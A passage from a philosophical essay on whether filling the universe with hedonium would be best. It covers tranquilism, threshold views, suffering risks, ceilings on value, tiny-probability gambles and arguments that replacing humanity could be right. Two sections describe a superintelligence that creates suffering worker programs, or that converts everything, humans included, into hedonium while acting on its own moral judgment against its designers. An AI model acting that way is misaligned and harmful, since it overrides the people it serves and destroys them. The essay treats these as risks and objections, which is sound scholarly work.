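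Gloor extends tranquilism to unconsciousness, which he thinks is as good as any experience, since nobody is there to crave anything. As on the Epicurean view of pleasure, a universe of hedonium would then be no better than an empty one, and a single craving anywhere in it would make it worse than an empty one. But he doesn't offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory. People's goals may matter as well as their experiences, so a tranquilist can still object to killing someone who wants to live.

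Vinding cites Teo Ajantaival's defence of "minimalist" axiologies, theories of value on which nothing makes up for suffering and things are valuable only because they reduce suffering or other unmet needs. Friendship, for example, relieves loneliness and helps people through illness. Tracing these effects each time would be tiresome, so we may have come to think of friendship as good in itself. We could similarly be wrong to think that happiness is good in itself, but this explanation isn't evidence that we are.

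### From mild misery to torture

One argument for a threshold doesn't depend on any theory of pleasure. Mogensen derives it from two premises that many people find plausible.

1. Some number of lives of torture, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall only just short of being worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that aren't worth living will make the whole addition bad.

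He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the ranking is consistent from one pair to the next, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

A drab life is one that falls just short of being worth living. If one life of torture were no worse than a thousand drab lives, two would be no worse than 2,000, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion. That contradicts the first premise, so one life of torture must be worse than any number of drab lives. The second premise implies that adding a galaxy of blissful lives would be bad if enough drab lives were added with it. One life of torture is worse than all of those drab lives, so adding the galaxy with one life of torture instead would also be bad. This holds however large and blissful the galaxy is.

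Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion and looks for ways to avoid it. A supporter of the total view can reject the first premise. On that view, if a life of torture has welfare −1,000,000 and a drab life has welfare −0.01, more than 10¹⁸ drab lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture. Philosophers call this the reverse repugnant conclusion. Someone who has accepted the original repugnant conclusion has little reason to reject this one.

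The second premise is false if some lives are so good that no number of drab lives could outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory on which goods such as autonomy and meaning take priority over any amount of lesser goods and bads. The theory would also support optimism about the world today, because the brief lives of countless fish and chickens, which may be not quite worth living, could never outweigh the best human lives. But hedonium may have neither autonomy nor meaning, so its advocates could use this theory only if they claimed the same priority for intense bliss.

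### Steps from agony to a pinprick

Ord argues that strict negative utilitarianism is callous. He imagines a utopia in which someone pricks her thumb on a rose thorn, but the smell of the rose has already outweighed the pain for her. A strict negative utilitarian would have to prefer preventing the prick, even if that left everybody with no pleasures except piped music and potatoes. A tranquilist could reply that nobody would be worse off if they didn't crave anything more, though few people would find this reassuring.

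Threshold views avoid this case because they allow happiness to outweigh a pinprick. Ord argues against them using a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next, the agony is only finitely many times as bad as the pinprick. Ord suggests that a happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so if happiness keeps adding value, enough happy years can outweigh the agony.

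The argument doesn't show how many years would be enough. The table assumes a series of 1,000 steps.

| How much worse each pain is than the next | Agony compared with a pinprick |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 21,000 times as bad |
| 10 per cent | About 2.5 × 10⁴¹ times as bad |
| 100 per cent | About 10³⁰¹ times as bad |

Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people would live about 10⁴⁰ happy years in a century. If each step were 10 per cent and it took a full happy year to outweigh a pinprick, everyone in the supercluster would have to live happily for about 25 centuries to make up for one person's agony. A happy year is surely worth far more than a pinprick, so the time needed would be shorter. Still, someone can accept that happiness could in principle outweigh any suffering but doubt that it ever will.

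Defenders of a threshold have to reject a step in the argument. They could say that some pain is infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, but this is hard to believe. They could say that the happiness needed to make up for a pain rises faster and faster as pains approach the threshold, but the amount would still jump from finite to infinite. They could also say that the value of happiness has a ceiling, which raises further questions about scale. Or they could follow Rachels in denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

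Threshold views also fit badly with how people treat risk. Someone who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny chance of terrible injury for the sake of a pleasant meal. If ten billion people each take a one-in-a-million chance of extreme suffering for such a meal, about 10,000 of them will probably suffer it. On a strict threshold view, this outcome is bad no matter how much the others enjoy their meals, even though every person thought the risk worth taking.

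### Destroying the world

The philosopher R. N. Smart named negative utilitarianism in a 1958 reply to Popper. He pointed out that, under this view, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so, since nothing else would prevent as much suffering. According to Ord, Popper answered that he had meant the reduction of suffering as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and never as a test of right action.

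Threshold views seem to lead to the same conclusion if the future has enough people in it. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. If one life of torture were enough to make the future bad, we should expect at least one such life unless each person's chance of it were below one in 10²⁸. Even if it took ten billion such lives, the chance would have to be below one in 10¹⁸ for us to expect fewer than that.

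Mogensen suggests two replies. The first is that the threshold might be so low that possibly nobody will ever live a life that bad. The second is that a threshold view only ranks outcomes, so someone who holds it can think that an empty world would be better and still think it wrong to empty it. The second reply is a good defence against the charge of favouring mass murder, but it doesn't help the case for expansion, because if an empty galaxy is better than a populated one, leaving it empty harms nobody.

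The Center for Reducing Suffering, replying to Johan Gustafsson, another critic of negative utilitarianism, points out that he concedes that many common objections to the view have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, which can favour killing everyone to make room for happier beings. Defenders have also criticised how Ord presents the debate. Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without caveats or references to work that disputes them, and the Center's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* adds that he misrepresents Popper. Neither complaint rebuts the argument from small steps.

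### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Someone who accepts no threshold can still worry about what expansion might produce. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. This could happen even if nearly everyone were happy. If one in a million of Bostrom's 10²³ biological people lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁷ people, about a million times as many as have ever been born.

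Sotala and Gloor also consider futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, either for a time or over the whole of history. A classical utilitarian might accept a bad period for the sake of a better one later, but would never accept a history with more unhappiness than happiness in total.

Suffering can occur on this scale without anyone wanting it. Farmers keep animals in bad conditions mostly because it is efficient, and people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Sotala and Gloor worry that a superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, might build worker programs that feel pain because pain was the most efficient way to control them. It might also simulate conscious beings in order to study them. A superintelligence whose goal was to maximise happiness could do these things too. If it took Bostrom's estimate of the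 lives lost to each second of delay literally, it might send out probes run by suffering programs rather than take the time to design ones that didn't suffer.

There are also reasons for optimism. Sotala and Gloor report West's argument that people are usually lazy rather than cruel, so better technology may remove suffering by making it inefficient to cause, as growing meat from cells might do in farming. Many people also want happiness for its own sake, while hardly anyone wants suffering. On Shulman's assumptions, this could be enough for happiness to outweigh suffering overall, though such a future could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

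S-risks are important even if suffering counts only as much as happiness. If a universe of hedonium is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a universe of dolorium −100, then moving one percentage point of probability from the empty universe to hedonium raises the expected value by 1, while moving it from dolorium to hedonium raises it by 2. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the second move raises it by 11. People who value friendship, knowledge or satisfied preferences also have reason to care about s-risks, since minds in torment are unlikely to have much of any of these.

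Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both probability and severity. The claim about probability is harder to support, because listing ways something could happen doesn't show how likely it is. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce either s-risks or the risk of extinction without increasing the other.

Taking longer to design probes that don't suffer might be such a measure, provided the delay didn't make extinction more likely. On Bostrom's figures, a ten-year delay would lose roughly one part in 100 million of what galaxies could support over a billion years. Even someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight should accept the delay if it would turn more than one part in 200 million of the universe from dolorium into hedonium.

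## Whether value keeps growing with scale

Comparing shares of the universe in this way assumes that value keeps growing with scale, the sixth of the seven commitments. If value instead approaches a ceiling, a civilisation with a few thousand happy worlds might gain so little from expanding that even a slight risk of creating suffering would be enough reason to stop.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future using gambles. Human extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, which is what we would get if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of cases, has a value of 1. Any other future has a value of p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A "mostly great" future has a value above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that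 we are very unlikely to reach a mostly great future without a serious effort to find out what is best and bring it about. They call a view "easygoing" if it implies that many futures would be mostly great.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Most people would take the utopia, which implies that they consider it more than a tenth as valuable as the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this intuition is mistaken, because nearly every way of relating value to scale is fussy.

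### Linear value

On a linear view, value rises in proportion to the resources used well, and each region of the universe adds separately to the total. A perfect Milky Way alone would therefore achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

It also matters what the resources are used for. If regions contribute separately, some arrangement of matter yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it might be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this arrangement is a thousand times as efficient as ordinary happy lives. A civilisation that filled every galaxy with happy lives would have a value of 0.001. If it gave a tenth of its resources to the best arrangement, the value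 would rise to about 0.1, and it would need to give about half to reach 0.5. (Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a mostly great future requires almost all the available resources, but on their own definition half of them, perfectly used, would be enough.)

How fussy a linear view is therefore depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the gap to be very large. They point out that wealth, city sizes and citations vary enormously, with a few cases far above the rest, and that experiences seem to vary the same way. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he meant it literally, but they think minds unlike ours might feel far more than he did.

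This evidence is suggestive, but it mostly concerns pleasure. If rich human lives were the best use of resources, and different kinds of rich life were about equally good, any civilisation that spread such lives through most of the galaxies would have a mostly great future. On a linear view, a mostly great future would still require that scale, but it wouldn't require anything as specific as hedonium.

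### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Suppose instead that value has a ceiling of 1. An invented formula for this is

f(w) = w / (w + 1),

where w is the amount of good in the universe, counted in common-sense utopias that each occupy one star system. One utopia gives a value of 0.5, nine give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. It looks as if a few dozen star systems would be enough for anyone who accepts this formula.

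However, other civilisations may exist far beyond our reach. If they have already created an amount of good B and we add x, our contribution is f(B + x) − f(B). When B is vast compared with x, the curve is almost straight between B and B + x, so

f(B + x) − f(B) ≈ f′(B) × x,

where f′(B) is the slope of the curve at B. The slope is tiny, but it is nearly the same for every unit we add. If B is 10³⁰, for example, one utopia adds about 10⁻⁶⁰, and 10²² utopias, one for every star we could reach, add about 10⁻³⁸. That is 10²² times as much, to within one part in 100 million. Anyone choosing between these options would choose as if value were linear.

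The average view behaves similarly. If N beings exist elsewhere with average welfare b, adding n beings with average welfare a changes the universe's average by n(a − b)/(N + n). When N is vastly larger than n, this change is almost exactly proportional to n.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a view with a ceiling on the value of the whole universe is linear in practice. They think a vast number of alien civilisations very probably exist, because the universe seems far larger than the part we can observe. But suppose we assign a one-in-a-trillion probability to being alone. If we are alone, one utopia would raise the value of the universe from 0 to 0.5, and filling every galaxy would raise it to nearly 1. Multiplied by one in a trillion, these gains are 5 × 10⁻¹³ and about 10⁻¹², far larger than the 10⁻³⁸ we could add to a crowded universe. A single utopia would therefore achieve about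 half of the possible value in expectation, which would make the view easygoing.

If value has a ceiling, what we should do can depend mainly on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. An act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true could then be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false, because extra help adds almost nothing to a universe that is already wonderful.

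### A ceiling on what humanity contributes

Someone who doesn't want her choices to depend on aliens could apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. But then she may care more about humanity's contribution than about how well the universe goes. Suppose distant civilisations have produced either 10 or 20 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case. Plan B adds 21 units if the others produced 10, and 1 unit if they produced 20. Plan B seems clearly better, since the universe would end up with an even chance of 21 or 31 units rather than of 20 or 30. But if we apply f to humanity's contribution alone, Plan A scores 0.91 and Plan B averages only 0.73. Preferring Plan A for this reason violates what philosophers call stochastic dominance.

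She must also decide how to combine good things with bad ones. She can apply the formula to each separately, so that g units of good and b units of bad have a value of f(g) − f(b), or she can subtract first and then apply the formula, which gives f(g − b). Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. With the invented formula, the first future scores 0.41 if we count separately and 0.90 if we count jointly. The second scores 0.83 either way.

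Counting good and bad things separately makes the value of a large civilisation extremely sensitive to suffering. Suppose 10²² star systems are all flourishing except one, which is as bad as each of the others is good. The total value is f(10²² − 1) − f(1), which is just under 0.5, so one bad system is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with the world spending the same fraction of its wealth on bad things. They say this would be less than a ten-millionth of a cent, but on their figure of $400 trillion for global wealth it is about four millionths of a cent. If bad things count for more than good ones, even less suffering is enough.

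The formula also limits how bad things can get, which is hard to accept. Once there are a million units of bad, any further amount, however large, lowers the value by less than a millionth, and a hundredth of a unit of good would make up for it. Removing this limit avoids the problem but makes the view even more sensitive to suffering.

When goods and bads are counted jointly, plenty of good can offset a fair amount of bad, but small changes can matter far too much. Suppose one unit of good offsets one unit of bad, and the future contains a million galaxies of flourishing and a million of misery. Its value is 0, the same as extinction. Adding a single utopia around a single star raises the value to 0.5, which puts the future on the edge of being mostly great, although almost nothing about it has changed.

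In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader of the essay's summary suggests measuring value as average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. Adding one utopia to two million galaxies then barely changes the value, because it barely changes the average or the size. A respondent credits a version of this view to Yew-Kwang Ng and agrees that it avoids the sudden jump, but objects that it still has to apply to humanity's contribution alone, that it doesn't let each region of the universe contribute separately, and that it would probably make near-term extinction look good in expectation. Extinction would look good if very good futures have limited value and very bad ones don't, because a small chance of a very bad future then outweighs a large chance of a very good one.

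Moorhouse and MacAskill say much less about value that grows ever more slowly but never reaches a ceiling. They set such views aside because they think they are less plausible and fussier than views with a ceiling, and still open to the objections to linear value. They may be right, but such a view needn't be very fussy. Suppose the value of w utopias is the logarithm, to base 10, of 1 + w. Utopias in all 10²² star systems would then have a value of 22. Utopias in only the Milky Way's 5 × 10¹¹ systems would have a value of 11.7, more than half of that, and a single utopia would have only about 1 per cent of it. Someone with this view would have a strong reason to settle the galaxy and a much weaker one to go beyond it.

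Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that easygoing views are unlikely to be right, because they cover only a narrow range of the possible views and have serious defects. The narrow range shows little by itself, since a true theory can be one of many possible theories. The defects are better evidence, but linear views have serious defects too.

### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for fussiness without relying on scale. They suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. One very low score then makes the whole product low. If the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.02.

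In their example there are five factors, and each score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the other scores are. The average score is ½, and for independent factors the average of the product is the product of the averages:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 0.03.

Three quarters of futures score below 0.034. Moorhouse and MacAskill give 0.48 as the score of the best feasible future, but this is the 99.9th percentile, while their own definition uses the 99.99th, which is about 0.64. Only about one future in 160 is mostly great when measured against 0.64.

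The model illustrates their claim well but is weak evidence for it, because the result comes largely from the assumptions. Each of these changes makes a large difference:

- **The factors rise and fall together.** A society wise enough to get one thing right may get the others right too. If all five scores are always equal, the average value rises from 1/32 to 1/6, and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great.
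- **Very low scores don't occur.** If each score is equally likely to be anything from 0.8 to 1, the average value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.
- **The factors add.** If value is the average of the five scores, the average future scores 0.5.

Multiplication is reasonable for some factors, since happiness in a universe with no one in it is worth nothing. It is less obviously reasonable for diversity. A universe of happy, free people who were all rather alike would lack something, but it is hard to believe it would be nearly worthless.

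Carl Shulman objects that if value is so fragile, there may be little point in trying to improve the future. Fixing one factor still leaves many others wrong, so even a tenfold improvement might only raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the maximum. Shulman thinks it would be far better to prevent a disaster in a world otherwise on course to get everything right.

MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of factors. In the model, raising one factor from an average of ½ to a guaranteed 1 doubles the expected value. The increase is about 0.03 with five factors and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ with 100. Shulman's objection is therefore very strong against the view that almost everything has to go right, but weak against the essay's own example.

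A low score can also be misleading, because a small fraction of a very large maximum can still be a large amount. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value can sound barren, though it might be far better than the world today, and all the joy and discovery in it would be real.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

On a linear view, a common-sense utopia that occupies one star system in 10²² has about 10⁻²² of the value of a near-best future. A gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, has an expected value of about 10⁻⁵ on the same scale. The gamble is then about 10¹⁷ times as good as having the utopia for certain, although it would almost certainly kill everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone can accept this ranking and still refuse such gambles, but many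 people would say that the gamble is worse than the utopia, not merely wrong to take.

The alternatives to this ranking are also hard to accept, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story in which you are dying and God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering new swaps, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

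Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory about the value of uncertain prospects must be at least one of reckless, timid or non-transitive. Reckless theories imply that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than any certain good if its finite payoff is large enough. Timid theories imply that, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Non-transitive theories allow each gamble in a sequence to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first, as Rachels would. Someone who maximises expected value will be reckless if value grows linearly with scale and timid if value has a ceiling.

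The argument against timidity can be used to defend long-shot gambles. It starts with a raffle ticket that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change to the prize means that winning saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the rest of the time. This is surely better, since a winner will almost always save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the ticket has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the last ticket is better than the first. A theory on which the larger prize can't justify the small loss of probability implies that at least one of these changes isn't an improvement.

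Timid theories can also make our choices depend on people we can't affect. Suppose a distant galaxy may contain a certain number of happy people, whatever we do. One option would create the same number of happy people here in some unlikely case in which the distant galaxy is empty. The other would create a trillion times as many here if the distant people exist, which is over a trillion times more likely than that case. The second option seems far better, but for some numbers a timid theory must deny this, because only the first makes it more likely that there are any happy people at all.

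We can't simply ignore tiny probabilities, because every possible future is improbable if described in enough detail, so we would have to ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version, which ignores only unusually good or bad outcomes whose combined probability is below a threshold, except to break ties. This still requires a sharp cutoff. If the threshold is 0.00001, a large enough payoff with a probability of 0.000011 is still better than any certain good. And creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

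Recklessness faces problems that don't depend on our intuitions about enormous numbers or on the suspicion that anyone offering such a gamble is lying. The St Petersburg gamble offers a ½ chance of 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. If you owned one such gamble and could swap it for another just like it, you would prefer the other gamble to whatever prize yours turned out to give. So it seems that the other must be better, but the two are exactly alike. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a version of this problem, whether or not it uses expected value, unless it gives up an even more obvious principle about comparing gambles.

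A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asks whether aiming for a near-best future is a gamble of this kind, since Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic about reaching one. The reader would rather make reliable improvements and settle for a very good future. On a linear view, the answer depends on the probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of filling the universe with the best things would be far better than a guaranteed perfect galaxy, and 1 per cent is an ordinary risk. The plan would resemble the devil's last ticket only if the chance were minute.

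### An infinite universe

A reckless theory also implies that any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff. For any finite good and any probability p, however small, the theory implies that a chance p of some larger finite good is better. A chance p of an infinite good must be at least as good as that. A civilisation that accepted this might use its galaxies to look for new physics that could allow infinite happiness, even if success was extremely unlikely, instead of filling them with hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in a footnote that classical utilitarians might adopt such an aim, and they leave it for others to investigate.

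The universe may be infinite, with happy civilisations throughout it. Its total happiness would then already be infinite, and adding Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives would not increase it. If there were infinite suffering too, happiness minus suffering would have no definite value. The average view doesn't help, because a finite number of new people can't change the average of an infinite population. Putting a ceiling on the universe's value may not help either, because an infinite universe may already have reached it. Taken literally, these theories imply that nothing we can do, even torturing everyone on Earth, would make the universe better or worse.

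This is a good reason to stop comparing totals, but we can still care what happens and compare two outcomes region by region. If they are the same everywhere beyond our reach, and people within our reach are happier in one of them, that one is better. The region we can affect is finite, so the differences within it add up to a finite number, and we can still treat value as linear in practice.

But anyone who holds the total view and accepts this repair can no longer explain why one outcome is better than another by the size of the total. The repair also fails if our choices affect infinitely many beings, since the differences may then have no definite sum. Someone who puts a ceiling on the value of the universe, and then looks only at the differences we make, is again putting a ceiling on humanity's contribution and violating stochastic dominance.

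### Comparing what is at stake on different views

Since every view about scale has serious problems, most people should be uncertain which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example, using values they chose, in which someone divides her confidence equally between three views.

| Future | No ceiling | Ceilings on good and bad | Ceiling on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
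| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

One way to combine the views is to take the average of each row. The average for the common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. A certain utopia would therefore be as good as a 53.3 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. (The essay says 54 per cent, which is slightly too high.)

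This average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each view. A view's numbers represent only how it compares outcomes with one another, so we can choose any scale for them, just as a temperature scale can use degrees of any size. We could multiply the first column by 10,000 without changing what that view recommends, but the average would be very different. By writing 0 for extinction and 1 for the best feasible future in every column, we assume that all three views attach the same importance to the difference between those two outcomes.

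We could assume instead that the views agree about the difference between the worst future and extinction, or between the worst and the best. Or we could compare the views in pairs. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both the view without a ceiling and the view with a ceiling only on good, so a natural assumption is that these two agree about how bad the worst future is. The two views with a ceiling on good treat good things alike, so a natural assumption is that they agree about how good the best future is. To make both assumptions hold across all three views, we have to multiply the first column by 10,000.

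Moorhouse and MacAskill apply such methods to two plans. The safe plan has a 90 per cent chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future. The table below uses the values from their example and treats the near-best future as the best feasible one and the terrible future as the worst. Scores can be compared only within a row.

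| What the views agree on | Chance of the best future that equals a certain utopia | Safe plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 53.3% | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 40% | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst to best | 40% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairs of views | 0.026% | 167 | 1,667 |

Without changing her confidence in any of the three views, a person should regard the ambitious plan as far worse than extinction on one scale and ten times as good as the safe plan on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a statistical method, which gives each view's values the same spread across a range of possible outcomes. Under this method the two plans are almost equal, with the safe one slightly better.

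They reject the methods in the first three rows because these depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If we fix the value of the best feasible future at 1, then on a linear view, but not on a view with a low ceiling, this discovery makes any benefit of a known size count for less than a billionth as much as before. It seems absurd that learning about distant galaxies should make us almost ignore the linear view when deciding what to do on Earth.

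The pairwise method avoids this, and we get a similar result from another natural assumption, that one common-sense utopia has the same value on all three views. We then multiply the first column by 8,000, and the ambitious plan is still about nine times as good as the safe one. On either assumption, a good future adds far more value on the linear view than on the other two. This favours filling the universe even for someone who thinks that value probably has a ceiling.

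But the linear view may then dominate the decision. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who weighs moral theories by expected value, and has any confidence in a reckless theory, must become reckless too. If she thinks there is a one in a million chance that value is linear, a payoff a million times larger makes up for her doubt. Someone who rejected linear value because of the devil's tickets would still buy them.

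Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a way to resist this. Before we learned what our universe was like, influence would have mattered most on a linear view in universes where far more value was possible, perhaps an infinite amount. If we give each view more weight where the stakes are highest on that view, the linear view would lose most of its influence here in exchange for influence there, and we would decide what to do with our galaxies largely according to views with a ceiling.

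## From the best outcome to a permissible act

Even if hedonistic utilitarians are right in every earlier dispute and a universe of hedonium would be the best possible outcome, it might still be wrong to produce it, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which acts are permissible. Showing that it is permissible therefore also requires the seventh commitment, that it is permissible to bring about the best outcome even if this makes those who exist worse off.

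Maximising consequentialists think an act is right only if no alternative has a better outcome, so making the hedonium would be a duty and anything else would be wrong. Satisficing consequentialists think an act is right if its outcome is good enough, so bringing about the best outcome is permissible but optional. People who believe in constraints think that some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome. Many of them also think we are free to pursue our own aims even when we could do more good in other ways. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on such views, giving up our own resources to whoever would benefit most is often more than duty requires, and giving away other people's is wrong.

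Satisficing does little to protect people, though it sounds like the mildest form of consequentialism. Suppose any outcome worth at least 90 is good enough, leaving everyone alone would lead to an outcome worth 100, and murdering a rival would lead to one worth 99. Satisficing permits the murder. It also permits killing everyone to make hedonium, since the best outcome is certainly good enough. A satisficer would have to add a constraint to rule out either act.

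### Replacing the people who exist

A human body produces pleasure inefficiently, so a strict maximiser would want to use its atoms for something that produces more. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling a superintelligent machine to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were the true morality, the machine might convert everything within reach into hedonium. We would probably all die, because simulating existing human brains isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

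The mathematician Olle Häggström describes the resulting dilemma in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He asks whether a superintelligent machine would act on the true morality whatever its designers wanted. It would if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to obey. Philosophers dispute all three claims. If all three are true and hedonistic utilitarianism is the correct morality, building the machine would doom us. If hedonistic utilitarianism is correct but the machine wouldn't automatically follow it, the designers might be able to give it any aims they liked. They would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best, so to speak, for the universe.

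Most people find this choice hard, which suggests they think existing people have some claim that the ranking of outcomes leaves out. A convinced utilitarian may see no dilemma, because she thinks we ought to do whatever is best for the universe.

Philosophers have often objected that negative utilitarianism implies it would be right to destroy the world. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that classical utilitarianism faces objections at least as strong. In his Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total welfare would be greater, perhaps only slightly. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a paradise without suffering. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in both cases. Dale Jamieson described a similar problem in 1984, but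 Knutsson says academic philosophers have barely mentioned it since.

### What utilitarians can reply

One reply is that replacing us wouldn't be so terrible. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks we should step down if wiser and happier beings can take our place, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may be thinking of a gradual, peaceful succession, which would need no killing. Knutsson answers that the least objectionable killings prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an animal in pain or a police officer shoots an attacker, whereas killing people to make room for extra happiness does not.

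A utilitarian might instead distrust our reactions to such cases. A commenter in the online discussion *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought experiments?* compares these reactions to those people have to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle that most people get wrong. It would be a mistake to build a new theory of probability to fit the popular answer. But we can check the answer to the Monty Hall problem by playing the game a few hundred times and counting the wins, and no comparable test would show that it is right to kill everyone.

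The same commenter argues that personal identity doesn't matter, and asks why it would be bad if someone vaporised you in your sleep and a perfect clone appeared a millisecond later. Perhaps it wouldn't be bad, but the clone would have your memories, finish your work and look after your children, while hedonium would do none of these things. You can therefore accept the clone as a good enough successor, because it carries on your life, and still reject hedonium.

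Utilitarians can also say that killing everyone would almost never have the best consequences in practice. Knutsson lists several reasons.

- People who cooperate and accommodate others' wishes are more likely to achieve their own most important goals.
- If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason as you do. Your decision to kill is then some evidence that they are doing things you would deplore.
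- An attempt to replace humanity using artificial intelligence might fail and create vast suffering, so a careful and peaceful approach would probably be better.

These are good reasons for anyone today, but they mostly weaken as an agent gains power and knowledge. The most practical ones would no longer apply to a civilisation that had tested its hedonium thoroughly and faced no resistance, and the proposal to optimise the universe is about a civilisation more like that than like ours. Knutsson adds that negative utilitarians can give much the same reasons for not destroying the world.

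The last reply, which Knutsson associates with R. M. Hare, is that people usually do the most good by following ordinary moral rules rather than by calculating consequences. A good utilitarian might therefore make herself into someone who would never kill everyone. Knutsson objects that her theory would still imply that the killing was right. The best character for most people may also not be the best for a president or dictator. If utilitarians should ever calculate consequences, they should surely do so when the stakes are this high.

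Knutsson aims to compare classical and negative utilitarianism, and he concludes that these replies help the first no more than the second. Someone who rejects both theories can treat this as a reason to look for a constraint.

### Rights, consent and separate lives

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians take a way of choosing that suits a single person and apply it to a whole society. A person can reasonably have a painful operation for the sake of better health later. But if Ann has the operation and Bob gets the better health, Ann gets no benefit that could make her pain worthwhile. Similarly, if we died to make room for hedonium, we would bear the whole loss, and beings who didn't yet exist would get all the pleasure.

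A utilitarian can agree that people are separate and that each matters for their own sake, as Chappell does in reply to the complaint about containers. She can still hold that enough benefits to some people can outweigh a harm to another. Most critics of utilitarianism accept something similar when they say that a lifeboat should go to five strangers rather than one. To object to the killing, they also need to claim that people have a right not to be used for the benefit of others.

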